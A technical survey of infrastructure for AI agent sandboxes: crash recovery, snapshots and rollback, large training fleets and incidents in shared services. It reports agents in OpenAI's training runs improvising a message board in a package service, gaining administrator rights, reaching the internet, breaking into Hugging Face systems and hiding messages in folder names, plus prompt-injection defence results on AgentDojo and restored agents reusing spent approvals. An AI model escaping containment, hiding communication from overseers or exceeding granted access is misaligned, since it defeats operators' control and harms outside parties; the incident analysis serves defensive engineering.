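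A program that seems to have crashed may only have lost its network connection and may come back later. To avoid having two drivers at once, a new driver logs an entry that puts it in charge, and the other programs ignore any intention the old driver logs after that entry. This doesn't stop an old executor from finishing an action it has already started, so the operator has to either cut the old executor off from outside services or use services that tolerate repeated requests.

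### The case against ordinary replay

Companies already use "durable workflow" systems, such as Temporal, to run long jobs that survive crashes. These systems save the result of each step. After a crash, they rerun the program from the beginning, using the saved results in place of completed steps until they reach the unfinished one. The program has to take the same path each time, and *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) notes that Temporal relies on deterministic workflow code for this reason.

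Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that durable workflows don't suit agents. Developers of such a workflow have to lay out the steps in advance and write an action that undoes each one. An agent's model chooses the next step while the task is running, and that step may be a script that nobody knows how to undo. The researchers also reject replaying all the commands on a fresh machine, because the outside systems that the agent has changed don't return to their starting point.

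The unpredictability of models is a weaker objection, because their responses can be saved. LogAct does this, so a new driver can read the responses back without calling the model again. Anthropic's Managed Agents also resumes from its session log, and a workflow system could store responses too. An interrupted step is harder to handle, but conventional software also has this problem. *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that a correctness proof for Durable Functions, a workflow system from Microsoft, leaves out calls to outside services because repeated attempts can cause visible duplicates. The problem is worse for agents mainly because nobody has written the undo step beforehand.

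### How well LogAct recovered

To test recovery, Balakrishnan and colleagues had an agent compute checksums, short codes that identify a file's contents, for 2,000 folders. They repeated the task until one run took longer than three minutes, then stopped that run after 1,184 folders. A second agent read the first agent's logged intentions, counted the finished lines in the output file and worked out that 816 folders were left. It also noticed that the first agent's script listed files very slowly, and replaced it. The inspection took 31 seconds, and processing the remaining folders took 0.36 seconds.

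This was a fairly easy case, because the output file had survived and computing a checksum twice does no harm. The second agent's prompt also told it to avoid repeating work and to fix anything obviously slow. The test shows that a model can make good use of a log, but not that it can resolve an interrupted payment. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that this kind of recovery leaves a system in a clean state.

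They also used AgentDojo to test whether voters can stop harmful actions. With an older model from 2024, attacks succeeded in 48.2% of cases without protection. A voter with fixed rules cut this to 1.4%, but the agent then completed only 49.5% of harmless tasks, down from 81.4%. Adding a second voter, a language model that could overrule the rules, raised completion to 78.4% and left the attack success rate at 1.4%. The attacks that still succeeded changed only the agent's reply, so there was no action for a voter to block. The two voters increased the average task time by 82%, from 6.7 to 12.2 seconds.

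The results probably overstate how well the voters work, because a model wrote the rules after looking at the older model's runs on the same benchmark. A newer model without voters completed 91.8% of the harmless tasks and resisted every attack. It may have seen the benchmark in training, but its results make it hard to tell how much voters would add to a current model.

### Restoring processes as well as files

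If a sandbox's disk is deleted along with it, the replacement needs a snapshot to restore from. Restoring only the files can leave the sandbox in an inconsistent state, because a program that keeps running during the restore may still have the newer versions in memory. Restarting the program avoids the mismatch but loses its progress, so the agent has to repeat earlier commands to get back to the same point.

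*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how long different methods take to save and restore an agent's work. Its test agent tried one fix for a bug, then went back and tried another, with about 26 saves and 28 restores per run.

| System | Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-and-replay | Copies the files, restarts the agent and repeats its commands | 313 ms, once per run | 14.2 seconds |
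| E2B | Saves changes to the microVM's disk and memory | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Saves changes to the virtual machine's disk and memory | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | Saves changes to the agent's files and processes | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

Copying files took only 4% of the 14.2 seconds in the first row. The rest went on restarting the agent and repeating commands.

DeltaBox is faster because little changes from one step to the next. On average, 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files change. To save the files, it makes the current layer read-only and puts a new writable layer on top. To save a process, it keeps a frozen copy from which it can quickly start a new one. It does this while the agent waits for the model, so the agent isn't noticeably delayed. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of total run time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1–2%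 with DeltaBox.

These gains matter most for agents that return to earlier states often. An agent that fixes one bug and saves its work only when idle could tolerate a one-second save. The 1.9-millisecond figure applies only to a restore inside a running microVM, so it doesn't measure how quickly an operator could replace a microVM that has failed. Frozen copies also take up memory, and without a limit on their number, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves.

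*Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back files alone over 15 trials.

### Undoing changes in a database

Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, tries to restore the sandbox and outside services together. Otherwise, a restored report may no longer match the database, as in their example. Between tool calls, Planarian takes a snapshot by freezing the sandbox, saving its files and processes, and recording how many calls the agent has made to outside services. The snapshot is valid only if every step succeeds.

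To return to a snapshot, Planarian undoes every later call, starting with the most recent, and then restores the sandbox. It undoes the calls with compensating actions, which are new operations that reverse earlier ones. Suppose the agent changes 20 discount codes in the shop's database from upper to lower case. A proxy saves the 20 old rows, then makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one database transaction. To undo the change, the proxy writes the old rows back. If the proxy can't determine how to reverse a request, it blocks the request.

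Guo and colleagues tested the system by replaying recorded tasks, including the original waits for the model:

- On nine system-administration tasks, Planarian added 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for a method that saved a full copy each time.
- On 16 software build and configuration tasks, it added less than 3%, compared with 59% for full copies.
- On 50 database tasks, it added 3%.

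Only the database tasks involved undoing changes in an outside service, so the lower figures cover the sandbox alone. Planarian also does much of its work during waits for the model, and a faster model would leave less time to do this without adding delay.

Undo can also make agents more capable. In a version of the video game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier snapshots scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't, within 100 steps. Part of the gain came from the snapshots themselves, which may have affected the game's timing.

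The prototype can reverse only operations in SQL, the standard database language. It also assumes that nobody else changes the same data, which is rarely true of a shop's live database. If an employee corrected one of the 20 discount codes after the agent's change, restoring the old row would erase the correction.

Compensating actions have more general limits. A refund can fail, for example because the agent no longer has permission to make it. Even a successful refund doesn't undo everything, since the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime. If the agent has sent an email, the best it can do is send a correction.

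### When an old state is unsafe

Restoring a snapshot can be dangerous even when the snapshot is complete and undamaged. Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems, restored every run to a randomly chosen save point and looked for five kinds of failure. The examples below are simplified.

| Failure | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot leaves out something the agent needs | The system restores the conversation but not the edited file | 67.2% |
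| Parts of the snapshot come from different moments | The conversation records that the tests passed, but the file is from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent takes a different path the second time | A random selection of tests misses the one that failed before | 67.7% |
| The restored agent has no record of an outside action | The agent pays an invoice twice | 2.3% |

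Most of these runs wouldn't have led to a security breach. The researchers counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the outcome of the task, which includes many ordinary errors. But they built attacks on a sample of 30 failures, and all 30 worked. The figure for unrecorded actions is low because few tasks in the benchmarks change outside services. An agent that handles payments would face this problem much more often.

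E2B had neither of the first two failures because it saves files and memory together. This is good evidence for joint snapshots, though they didn't prevent the other failures. Planarian addresses part of the problem by leaving the conversation unchanged and adding a note that it has restored an earlier state. The model then has to take the note into account.

Restoring an agent can also bring back permissions it has already used or lost. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a restored agent still held a one-time approval it had already used. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again, while a service that recorded used approvals refused it. For the same reason, the control plane should store spending totals and a record of withdrawn permissions where a rollback can't reset them. Otherwise, an agent with a limit of $100 a day could spend the money,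 return to an earlier snapshot and spend it again.

### Recovery in everyday use

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected public reports about recovery in 50 agent systems. In the 128 reports of real use, the run recovered fully in 19, partly in 54 and not at all in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other ten. Resuming from a saved point worked fully in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. One user of the coding agent Aider lost some of their own unsaved changes when they undid a bad edit.

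Most of the reports came only from GitHub issues, which people usually open when something has gone wrong, so these figures aren't failure rates. But the reports describe problems that benchmarks can miss, such as sessions that resumed without their settings. Logs did better than the other methods, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because people could use them to find and repair the damage. Hapuarachchi found no agent product in everyday use that offered compensating actions for changes in outside systems.

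The experimental systems are also hard to compare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found no shared benchmark for recovery. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a demanding test that repeatedly stops the agent after it takes an outside action but before that action is recorded as complete. The test also includes a deliberately naive system that should produce duplicate actions.

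### What a replacement can get back

An operator can move the conversation out of the sandbox with little overhead. LogAct wrote about 80 kilobytes of log for a 30-second task, and most of that was the agent's standing instructions. The main overhead is a short wait, because the agent shouldn't act until the log has recorded what it intends to do. Keeping credentials outside also adds little overhead, and it means that restoring an old snapshot can't bring back a key the snapshot never contained.

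Working files take more resources to save, because the operator has to store copies elsewhere, but agents change so little in each step that frequent copies are practical. Running processes take the most resources, because saving them requires a snapshot of memory that matches the files. For a bug fix, it is often simpler to have the agent write a script that restarts the web shop, and accept losing the shop's temporary data.

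Restoring a snapshot does not undo changes the agent has made outside the sandbox. Idempotency keys prevent some repeated actions and compensating actions reverse some completed ones, but both depend on the service that receives the request. If the sandbox crashes during the invoice payment, the replacement sandbox can safely retry the payment only if the payment service recognises the original key. Otherwise, someone may have to ask the supplier whether the payment arrived.

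## Measurements from large sandbox fleets

Some of the most detailed figures on sandbox fleets come from companies that train models to work as agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If the task were to fix the discount-code bug, each attempt would need its own sandbox with a copy of the shop's repository, and one training job might make thousands of attempts at once.

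*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the fleet that DeepSeek uses to train and evaluate its models. One unit of the fleet has about 160 servers, or nodes, with 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory in total. This unit creates about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. It has run over 380,000 at once, about 2,400 per node or 13 per core, and has created more than 5,000 in a second.

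### From request to running sandbox

DeepSeek's training code runs on trusted servers, and the sandboxes are on a separate network. A request for a new sandbox goes through four steps:

1. An identity service checks who is asking and whether they have permission.
2. A placement engine rules out nodes that are unhealthy or lack the right hardware, picks a few of the others at random and chooses the least loaded of those.
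3. An API server forwards the request to the chosen node.
4. A program on the node checks how much capacity is really left, and either creates the sandbox or refuses. After a refusal, DSec tries another node.

The random choice in step 2 prevents several placement engines from overloading the same node. The engines work from slightly outdated load reports, so they would all pick the same node if each chose the least loaded one in the fleet.

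Later commands to the sandbox skip the placement step. Each sandbox's ID contains the identity of its node, so any API server can read the ID and forward the command. The server needs only a list of nodes, instead of a current table of up to 380,000 sandboxes or a database query for each command. DeepSeek can therefore add API servers freely, and if one fails, any other can take over its traffic. But the ID also ties the sandbox to one machine, so if that node dies, the API servers will keep forwarding commands to it.

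The placement engine and the monitor that supplies its load reports don't need persistent storage either. After a restart, the monitor rebuilds its record of the fleet's state by polling the nodes. DeepSeek regularly resets whole clusters to check that it can rebuild these services from their configuration files. Much of the control plane is easier to replace than a sandbox, because a sandbox holds an agent's unfinished work.

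Huang and colleagues don't report how many API servers they run or how much traffic each can carry. The evidence that this layer scales is that it handles the production load.

### Creating sandboxes too fast

Other companies found that the control plane reached its limit before the machines did. Reflection AI, which trains open models, runs its sandboxes on Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers across many machines. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company needed to create sandboxes faster than one control plane could manage. It now spreads them over more than 20 clusters, each with its own control plane. A stateless gateway picks a cluster for each new sandbox and returns the address, and later commands go straight to that cluster. Each added cluster therefore increases both sandbox and control plane capacity.

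*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks on one shared Kubernetes cluster. The team had started with a managed Amazon service, which by default allowed 30 calls a second to start or stop sessions. Even after Amazon raised some of the limits, so many sessions ended at once that stop requests reached about 117 a second, and tasks timed out.

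On the team's own cluster, the weak point was the admission webhooks, small services that can inspect or change a request for a new sandbox before Kubernetes accepts it. In one group of training runs, unreachable webhooks caused 99.5% of the failures to obtain a sandbox. The error logs that the team sampled pointed to a policy engine and a job queue. These checks fail closed, so sandboxes can't start while the webhooks are down, even if processors are free. One evaluation job that sent its requests without pacing them disrupted admission for other jobs too. The team then limited the request rate and ran three copies of the webhook service instead of one.

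Network addresses were another bottleneck. When Kubernetes placed 1,000 sandboxes by default, it put up to 65 on one node. A quarter of the sandboxes failed to get an address at first, and the slowest 1% took at least 57 seconds to become ready. When the team placed at most three on each node, none failed and the 57 seconds fell to 8. The team compared only one pair of runs, so other changes on the cluster may have contributed.

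| | DSec (DeepSeek) | Reflection AI's service | Sandman (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | About 160 nodes per unit | More than 20 clusters in two clouds | 378 processor nodes on a shared cluster |
| Most sandboxes at once | Over 380,000 | Not reported | 11,858 |
| Route for commands | Through an API server and the node | Directly to the sandbox's cluster | Directly to the sandbox |
| Isolation | Containers inside virtual machines, microVMs or full virtual machines | gVisor, or microVMs for some tasks | Ordinary containers |
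| Image files | Fetched as needed | Fetched as needed | Downloaded in full, then cached |

### Central rules, local enforcement

DeepSeek's training software sets which sites each task may reach, and a filter in the node's kernel enforces these rules on each sandbox. The rules can change while the sandbox is running. Each new node adds its own filtering capacity, so there is no central gateway for this traffic to overload. But the filter checks only addresses, ports and protocols, not contents.

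Reflection AI adds a shared service in each cluster. A component beside each sandbox drops forbidden traffic and sends the rest through the service, which logs requests by sandbox and stores copies of common packages. This gives operators better records, but the shared service has to grow with the traffic.

Enforcement on many machines can also fail without anyone noticing. Yan and colleagues found that six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could still reach the internet, because only a modified version of their software installed the block. In another check, an unrelated program on the cluster could run commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked, because nothing restricted incoming traffic. The team fixed both problems. With both network guards on, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

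None of the three companies describes a policy engine that approves or denies individual tool calls, such as refunds, so their figures are little evidence of how one would perform under heavy load.

### Idle processors, full memory

About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, averaged over their lives. They spend most of their time waiting for the model. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lives waiting.

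Operators can therefore overcommit, which means promising more capacity than the machine has. Suppose 100 sandboxes each request four cores and use 5% of them on average. The requests total 400 cores, but the sandboxes need only 20, plus some room for bursts.

Bursts still cause interference. In one DeepSeek test, a chess-playing agent with a time limit on each move ran 45.2% slower when other work took up half the node. Giving the agent priority and keeping unrelated work off the other half of its physical core reduced the slowdown to 17.3%.

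Memory is harder to share because a sandbox keeps using it while idle. If the agent has started the web shop to test it, the shop stays in memory while the agent waits for the model's next response. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that coding agents peaked at 2–4 gigabytes each. A machine with 128 gigabytes could hold only 32 to 64 of them if it reserved enough for each one's peak, and its processors would be less than 36% busy. Memory also limited Amazon's sandboxes on one type of node, which had enough processors for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21.

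Reserving enough memory for each sandbox's peak use wastes a lot of it. In a sample of 198 Amazon sandboxes, average use was 1.9% of the memory requested. But *AgentCgroup* also recorded changes in memory use of up to 2.9 gigabytes within one second. If several sandboxes grow like that together on an overcommitted machine, the machine has to stop a program or move some memory contents to disk, which is much slower. *TideSand* (2026) notes that the program slowed or stopped may be the one doing useful work, because idle sandboxes still occupy the memory it needs.

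DeepSeek accepts the risk of overcommitting and admits new sandboxes according to measured use. Amazon's team doesn't overcommit. Its sandboxes cost an estimated 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs they served, so packing them more tightly would have saved little.

### What stronger isolation costs

DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a node without trouble. An average node has about 1.6 terabytes of memory, which leaves roughly half a gigabyte per container or two gigabytes per microVM. Isolation overhead doesn't account for all of this fourfold difference, because the two kinds of sandbox do different tasks and neither figure is a hard limit.

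Some of it is, though. A microVM's separate kernel keeps its own copies of recently read files even when the host already has them. It also tends to hold on to memory it no longer needs. Huang and colleagues tested a remedy for each problem:

- Letting microVMs on the same node share the host's copy of a file cut peak memory use by 40.2%, but the highest processor load rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.
- Finding file data that a microVM hadn't touched recently, and returning that memory to the host, cut memory use over the whole run by 21.2%. The peak hardly changed.

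Using both gave the lowest memory use overall. Providers with many customers have less freedom to do this. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nanvix* that they can't use some memory-sharing techniques between customers, because one customer's program might be able to infer another's data from small timing differences.

MicroVMs use more memory than containers, but they protect against accidents as well as attacks. One of DeepSeek's agents ran a text search over the entire file system, which read a special kernel file, triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. A crash like that stops every container on the same kernel, but normally only one microVM. DeepSeek compromises by running groups of containers inside larger virtual machines, which gives the host some protection.

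Reflection AI first ran all its sandboxes on gVisor but moved some tasks to microVMs because gVisor didn't behave enough like ordinary Linux. Amazon's team kept ordinary containers and says it does not claim to protect against a malicious neighbour.

### How long does a sandbox stay?

Little's law connects the average number of sandboxes running (*L*), the average number created per second (*λ*) and the average time each one stays (*W*):

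*L* = *λ* × *W*

DSec's 3 million sandboxes a day come to about 35 a second (3,000,000 ÷ 86,400). With a peak of 380,000 running at once, the average sandbox lasts at most about 10,900 seconds, or three hours (380,000 ÷ 34.7). The actual average must be shorter because the average number running is lower than the peak.

It is probably a very loose one. In a sample from early 2026, half of DeepSeek's containers lasted no more than 17.4 minutes and half of its microVMs no more than 15.5, though the longest-lived 1% lasted more than three hours. If sandboxes lasted 30 minutes on average, an average of about 62,000 would be running at once, a sixth of the peak.

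Average load is a poor guide to how much capacity a control plane needs. A single DeepSeek job can request 32,000 sandboxes, which takes more than six seconds even at 5,000 a second, a rate over 140 times the daily average. At Amazon, one group of runs averaged 1.8 new sandboxes a second but reached 132 when two runs started together.

### Getting the files to the nodes

A sandbox starts from an image, a package containing its operating system files, tools and often the code for the task. The images and task files that DeepSeek used in one week totaled more than 130 terabytes, far more than a node can store. Keeping recent images on each node doesn't help much, because within a job a typical container image serves only three sandboxes and a typical microVM image serves one.

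Containers in DeepSeek's samples also read only between 4% and 13% of their image data. DSec therefore leaves the data in shared storage and fetches parts of it when a program opens them. Anything the sandbox writes stays on the node's own disk.

Huang and colleagues tested on-demand image loading by starting 8,192 containers on ten nodes with a real evaluation workload. When the nodes first downloaded every image in full, the work took over 60 minutes. With on-demand loading it took about 35 minutes, as fast as on nodes that already had all the images. On-demand loading also cut disk writes by 57%, from more than 1,600 gigabytes per node to about 700.

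A second experiment compared ways of adding the task's code and tools. Unpacking an archive inside every sandbox took 79 minutes for the whole workload, while attaching one shared, read-only copy took 45.

On-demand loading makes a sandbox depend on the shared storage for as long as it might open a new file, so a storage failure could presumably stop sandboxes that started hours earlier. The tests didn't measure this drawback. The storage system is also a common point of failure for several DSec units, whose nodes otherwise work separately.

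Images also limit where DeepSeek can add capacity. When its own nodes are more than 80% busy, it sends some new sandboxes to rented cloud machines. It keeps 30 terabytes of image files there, enough for about 70% of container tasks. The rest have to wait for room on its own nodes.

Amazon's team chose to download each image in full because loading it on demand would have needed extra software on every node. Creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds if the node had to fetch the image and 4.1 seconds if the image was already there. The team also tried keeping sandboxes ready for grading the model's work. This cut the typical wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds but multiplied the reserved processor time by about 2.5, and the team couldn't show that training ran faster once it was under way.

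### Boot times and what they leave out

Segarra and colleagues measured how long different environments took to start a small web server and return its first reply.

| Environment | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, with no sandbox | 3 ms | 19 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms |
| Unikraft | 321 ms | 348 ms |
| Firecracker, full boot | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms |
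| Nanvix, both virtual machines | 28 ms | 41 ms |
| Nanvix, with the shared machine already running | 7 ms | 11 ms |

The full-boot figure for Firecracker is much higher than the 125 milliseconds its developers reported in 2020, but this test also includes setting up the network and starting the web server. Nanvix, the researchers' own prototype, runs each program in a tiny virtual machine and handles files and network traffic in a larger one that a customer's programs share. Programs have to be recompiled for Nanvix, so it is a poor fit for an agent that installs packages as needed.

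Huici, who runs Unikraft, claims in *The Ten-Millisecond Agent* that the company's cloud service has start times of about 10 milliseconds and can hold hundreds of thousands of sleeping agents on one server. Huici labels these figures as illustrative. The 321-millisecond start time in the table doesn't refute them, because Segarra and colleagues tested the open-source version of Unikraft with general-purpose virtualisation software.

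Snapshots may get faster still. Hu, Li and Yang (2026) found in *AQUIFER* that 82.8% of the memory pages in their microVM snapshots contained only zeros, and that programs regularly used 5.5% of all pages. Their system loaded the regularly used pages first from a shared pool of memory and completed requests 2.2 times as fast as standard Firecracker, though on emulated hardware.

A quick boot doesn't guarantee quick delivery across a fleet. Yan and colleagues compared their service, Sandman, with CubeSandbox, which restores microVMs from snapshots. When creating one sandbox at a time, CubeSandbox took 0.08 seconds per sandbox and Sandman took 2.2 seconds. But when clients requested 10,000 at once, Sandman delivered all of them in about five minutes, while CubeSandbox delivered 7,740 that worked at the first command. The researchers had spent more effort tuning their own system, and they ran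 CubeSandbox in a virtualised set-up that may have disadvantaged it.

Boot time also matters less if the agent loop runs outside the sandbox and can call the model before a sandbox exists, as in Anthropic's redesign.

### When the training job stops first

DeepSeek often interrupts training jobs to give their GPUs to other work. In earlier versions, the agent loop ran inside the training job, so an interruption killed the loop but left the sandbox running. To recover, the training software replayed a log of the agent's commands, much as durable workflow systems do.

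Since its V4.1 model, DeepSeek has run the loop on DSec. One sandbox contains the agent and its tools, and a separate container manages the attempt. When the training job returns, it reconnects to both and continues. Until the job returns, DSec can free most of their memory by freezing containers and moving their memory to disk, or by saving microVMs as snapshots and shutting them down. The next request wakes them.

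This is simpler than replaying a log, but the sandbox and its manager hold the only complete record of the attempt. DSec's sandboxes are therefore disposable only after the attempt ends. Huang and colleagues did not evaluate this part, so there are no figures for how often recovery works or how long it takes.

### The case for keeping the machine

In *Code And Let Live* (January 2026), Kurt Mackey of the cloud company Fly.io goes further and argues that agents shouldn't have disposable sandboxes, which he calls obsolete. He says an agent that starts from a clean machine has to reinstall the project's dependencies for every pull request. Its developers have to set up outside databases to keep its data between tasks. Once the sandbox is gone, the agent can't monitor the program it wrote and fix it when users run into errors.

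Fly.io sells the alternative, a durable microVM called a Sprite that sleeps when idle and keeps its disk until the customer deletes it. Mackey acknowledges this commercial interest but says it doesn't make the argument wrong, and some of the evidence supports the argument. Mackey guesses that 99% of agent runs need less than 15 minutes, but the median DeepSeek sandbox lasts longer. Although those lifetimes include a lot of waiting, they suggest that short time limits would cut off more agents than Mackey assumes.

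Fly.io's staff use Sprites as both disposable and persistent sandboxes, according to the company's *Building Agents that Don't Break Themselves*. SpriteDoc, an internal troubleshooting agent, gets a new Sprite for each session and deletes it afterwards. A set-up for the personal agent Hermes keeps one Sprite per task, so the tools it installed last time are still there. In both cases the agent loop runs elsewhere. This mixed use is more persuasive than the claim that disposable sandboxes are obsolete, because troubleshooting produces little worth keeping, while a long project produces a lot.

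Even a durable machine doesn't need to hold its own keys. Fly.io's later *Everyone says computers now* describes a gateway that adds credentials to a Sprite's requests, much like the proxies at Browser Use and Anthropic. In Cundric's terms, the machine then has something worth preserving but no keys worth stealing. The same post says that Sprites can connect to any outside address by default, so data could leak from them, as it could from Browser Use's newer sandboxes.

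Durable machines also keep unwanted changes. If a malicious package changes a Sprite's settings during one task, the change will persist into the next. Amazon's team had a harmless version of this problem when it reused sandboxes for grading. Resetting the code repository didn't restore installed packages or remove leftover processes, so the team checked each sandbox before reusing it. How safe it is to reuse a machine evidently depends on the work. On one set of tasks, the team needed a fresh sandbox after only 8 of 64,199 checks. On another, it needed one after 23.7% of checks, often because the tests had rebuilt some files.

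Waking a machine also takes time. Fly.io reports that a Sprite takes about a second to wake, while a competitor, Blaxel, resumes in under 25 milliseconds. A one-second delay hardly matters if the agent then works for 20 minutes, but it adds up if the agent wakes a thousand times a day to check a queue.

### Training fleets and customers' agents

Agents that work for customers seem to be idle about as much as agents in training. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) collected data from over 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform and found long quiet periods with sharp spikes. Across the several kinds of agent and task it measured, processors were idle more than 80% of the time and memory more than 50%. The findings about overcommitting processors probably apply to customer-facing agents too, since both kinds of agent spend much of their time waiting for a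 model.

Customer traffic is likely to have smaller bursts than training, because customers mostly arrive independently, while a training job needs thousands of sandboxes within a few seconds. A provider might never need to start 5,000 sandboxes a second, but it may need to keep far more sleeping sandboxes than a training job does, because a customer can take days to answer an agent's question.

DeepSeek can also share memory between its sandboxes and decide how much risk to accept, because they all belong to one company. A provider has to assume that some customers will attack others, so it will probably fit fewer sandboxes on each node than DeepSeek does.

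Training can also tolerate losses that customers wouldn't. A hardware fault at Reflection AI destroyed about 7% of the groups of attempts in one training batch, and the company considered this acceptable and carried on. A shop couldn't accept an agent disappearing halfway through a list of refunds.

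## Incidents in shared services

A fleet can usually keep running after losing one sandbox, because each sandbox holds only one agent's work, but a fault in a service that thousands of sandboxes share can affect them all at once. Several companies have published detailed accounts of such faults, and in most of them the service that failed was a safeguard.

### OpenAI's package service

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI trained and tested agents in containers, with a new container for each run. Agents often need to install software packages, but OpenAI didn't want the containers to contact public package sites. It therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial product that stores packages and fetches them from elsewhere. The containers could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

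Many runs used the same Artifactory credential, according to OpenAI's later technical report. In its timeline, OpenAI calls this a "reader" credential, but agents could also use it to leave files. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy. The next day, agents in other runs found notes like this and added their own. The notes grew into a message board where agents asked for files and exchanged information, all without exploiting a security flaw.

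On 26 June, agents taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym exploited flaws in Artifactory to obtain administrator rights over it. They kept working there until late on 4 July, when the volume of their activity made the service unavailable. Engineers investigating the outage found the takeover the next day. They rebuilt the service, stopped giving the shared credential to new runs, blocked the functions that agents had exploited and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. The tests resumed on 7 July. Over the following week, agents used other flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

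### Disposable containers, lasting notes

When a run ended, OpenAI could delete its container, but whatever the agent had written to Artifactory stayed there, where other runs could find it. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator rights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose agents were responsible, describes thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The campaign continued after individual sandboxes ended because the agents kept their shared knowledge outside them.

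The containers followed the usual rule for stateless programs, which is to keep lasting data in a separate service, but OpenAI didn't separate runs from each other inside that service. The shared credential made this worse, because the service can't use a shared credential to tell which run left a note, and an operator can't revoke one run's access without affecting the others. Browser Use avoids both credential problems by giving each session its own token.

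Rebuilding Artifactory also couldn't remove what the models had learned. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for using improvised channels, which probably made them more likely to try again. In a training fleet, learned behavior therefore persists in the model even after the sandboxes are deleted.

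Read-only access would have helped, since an agent doesn't need to store anything to install a package. DeepSeek, for example, attaches a shared, read-only copy of a task's files to its sandboxes. But it can be hard to prevent all writing. After the rebuild, OpenAI's agents put their messages in folder names instead of files. OpenAI also gives a hypothetical example in which an agent hides a message in a web address, and other agents read it on a shared page that lists such addresses. A package service for untrusted agents probably needs a separate area for each run, or contents that only a trusted process can change.

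### The approved exit is software too

OpenAI's containers had no direct internet access, but they could use an approved package service. GitLab pointed out in an August 2026 analysis that this service had vulnerabilities and was connected to the internet. An agent that takes over an approved service can reach everything the service can reach.

Anthropic advised assuming that an agent can use every function an approved website offers. GitLab's point is harder to act on, because bugs may give an attacker additional functions that the operator can't list in advance. Artifactory's plug-ins, user accounts and support for several package formats all add code that an agent can attack. By Anderson's standards, OpenAI had sent the traffic through a checkpoint that agents could tamper with and that was far too large to test completely.

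The same concern applies to a credential proxy or a policy gateway, since both read requests from untrusted code while connected to something valuable. An agent may not need a network connection to affect programs outside its sandbox. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) compares the Artifactory case with what the Cloud Security Alliance calls a "trust handoff", in which an agent stays inside its sandbox but changes a file that a trusted program outside later uses.

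### What OpenAI changed

In the first round of repairs, OpenAI fixed the specific flaws it had found and kept the basic design. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

The second round went further. From 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in this research environment to run in a microVM, blocked all outgoing traffic at first, and then removed Artifactory from the environment altogether. OpenAI's longer-term plan has three parts:

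- High-risk or untrusted code from models runs in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that these sandboxes can still reach.

The virtual machines address a weakness, because two agents had also gained control of the machine around their container. But a stronger sandbox wouldn't have closed the main escape route, since the agents left through a service they were allowed to use. A second network layer wouldn't have closed it either if both layers had allowed access to Artifactory. The changes to supporting services therefore matter most in this case.

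High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service for specific tasks, and OpenAI will have to examine that service just as closely. In May, agents in an unrelated workload used the company's web cache to create content on an outside site, although people usually think of a cache as read-only.

OpenAI is also building tools that can quickly stop every test of a given kind. On 27 June, responders had traced a security alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A faster stop command wouldn't have changed that decision, so OpenAI is also writing rules about which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate.

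### Google Cloud's policy check

Central checks can also fail without an attacker. On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy disrupted Google's cloud services around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report. Ventrata's web checkout and payments had trouble during the outage.

Google sends outside requests through a system called Service Control, which checks whether each request has authorisation and stays within the customer's quota, the limit on how much of a service the customer may use. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database. The outage developed in three steps:

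1. On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The code would crash if a policy had certain fields blank, but no region noticed because no policy used the new check yet.
2. On 12 June, an update added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds.
3. Each region's Service Control read the policy, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

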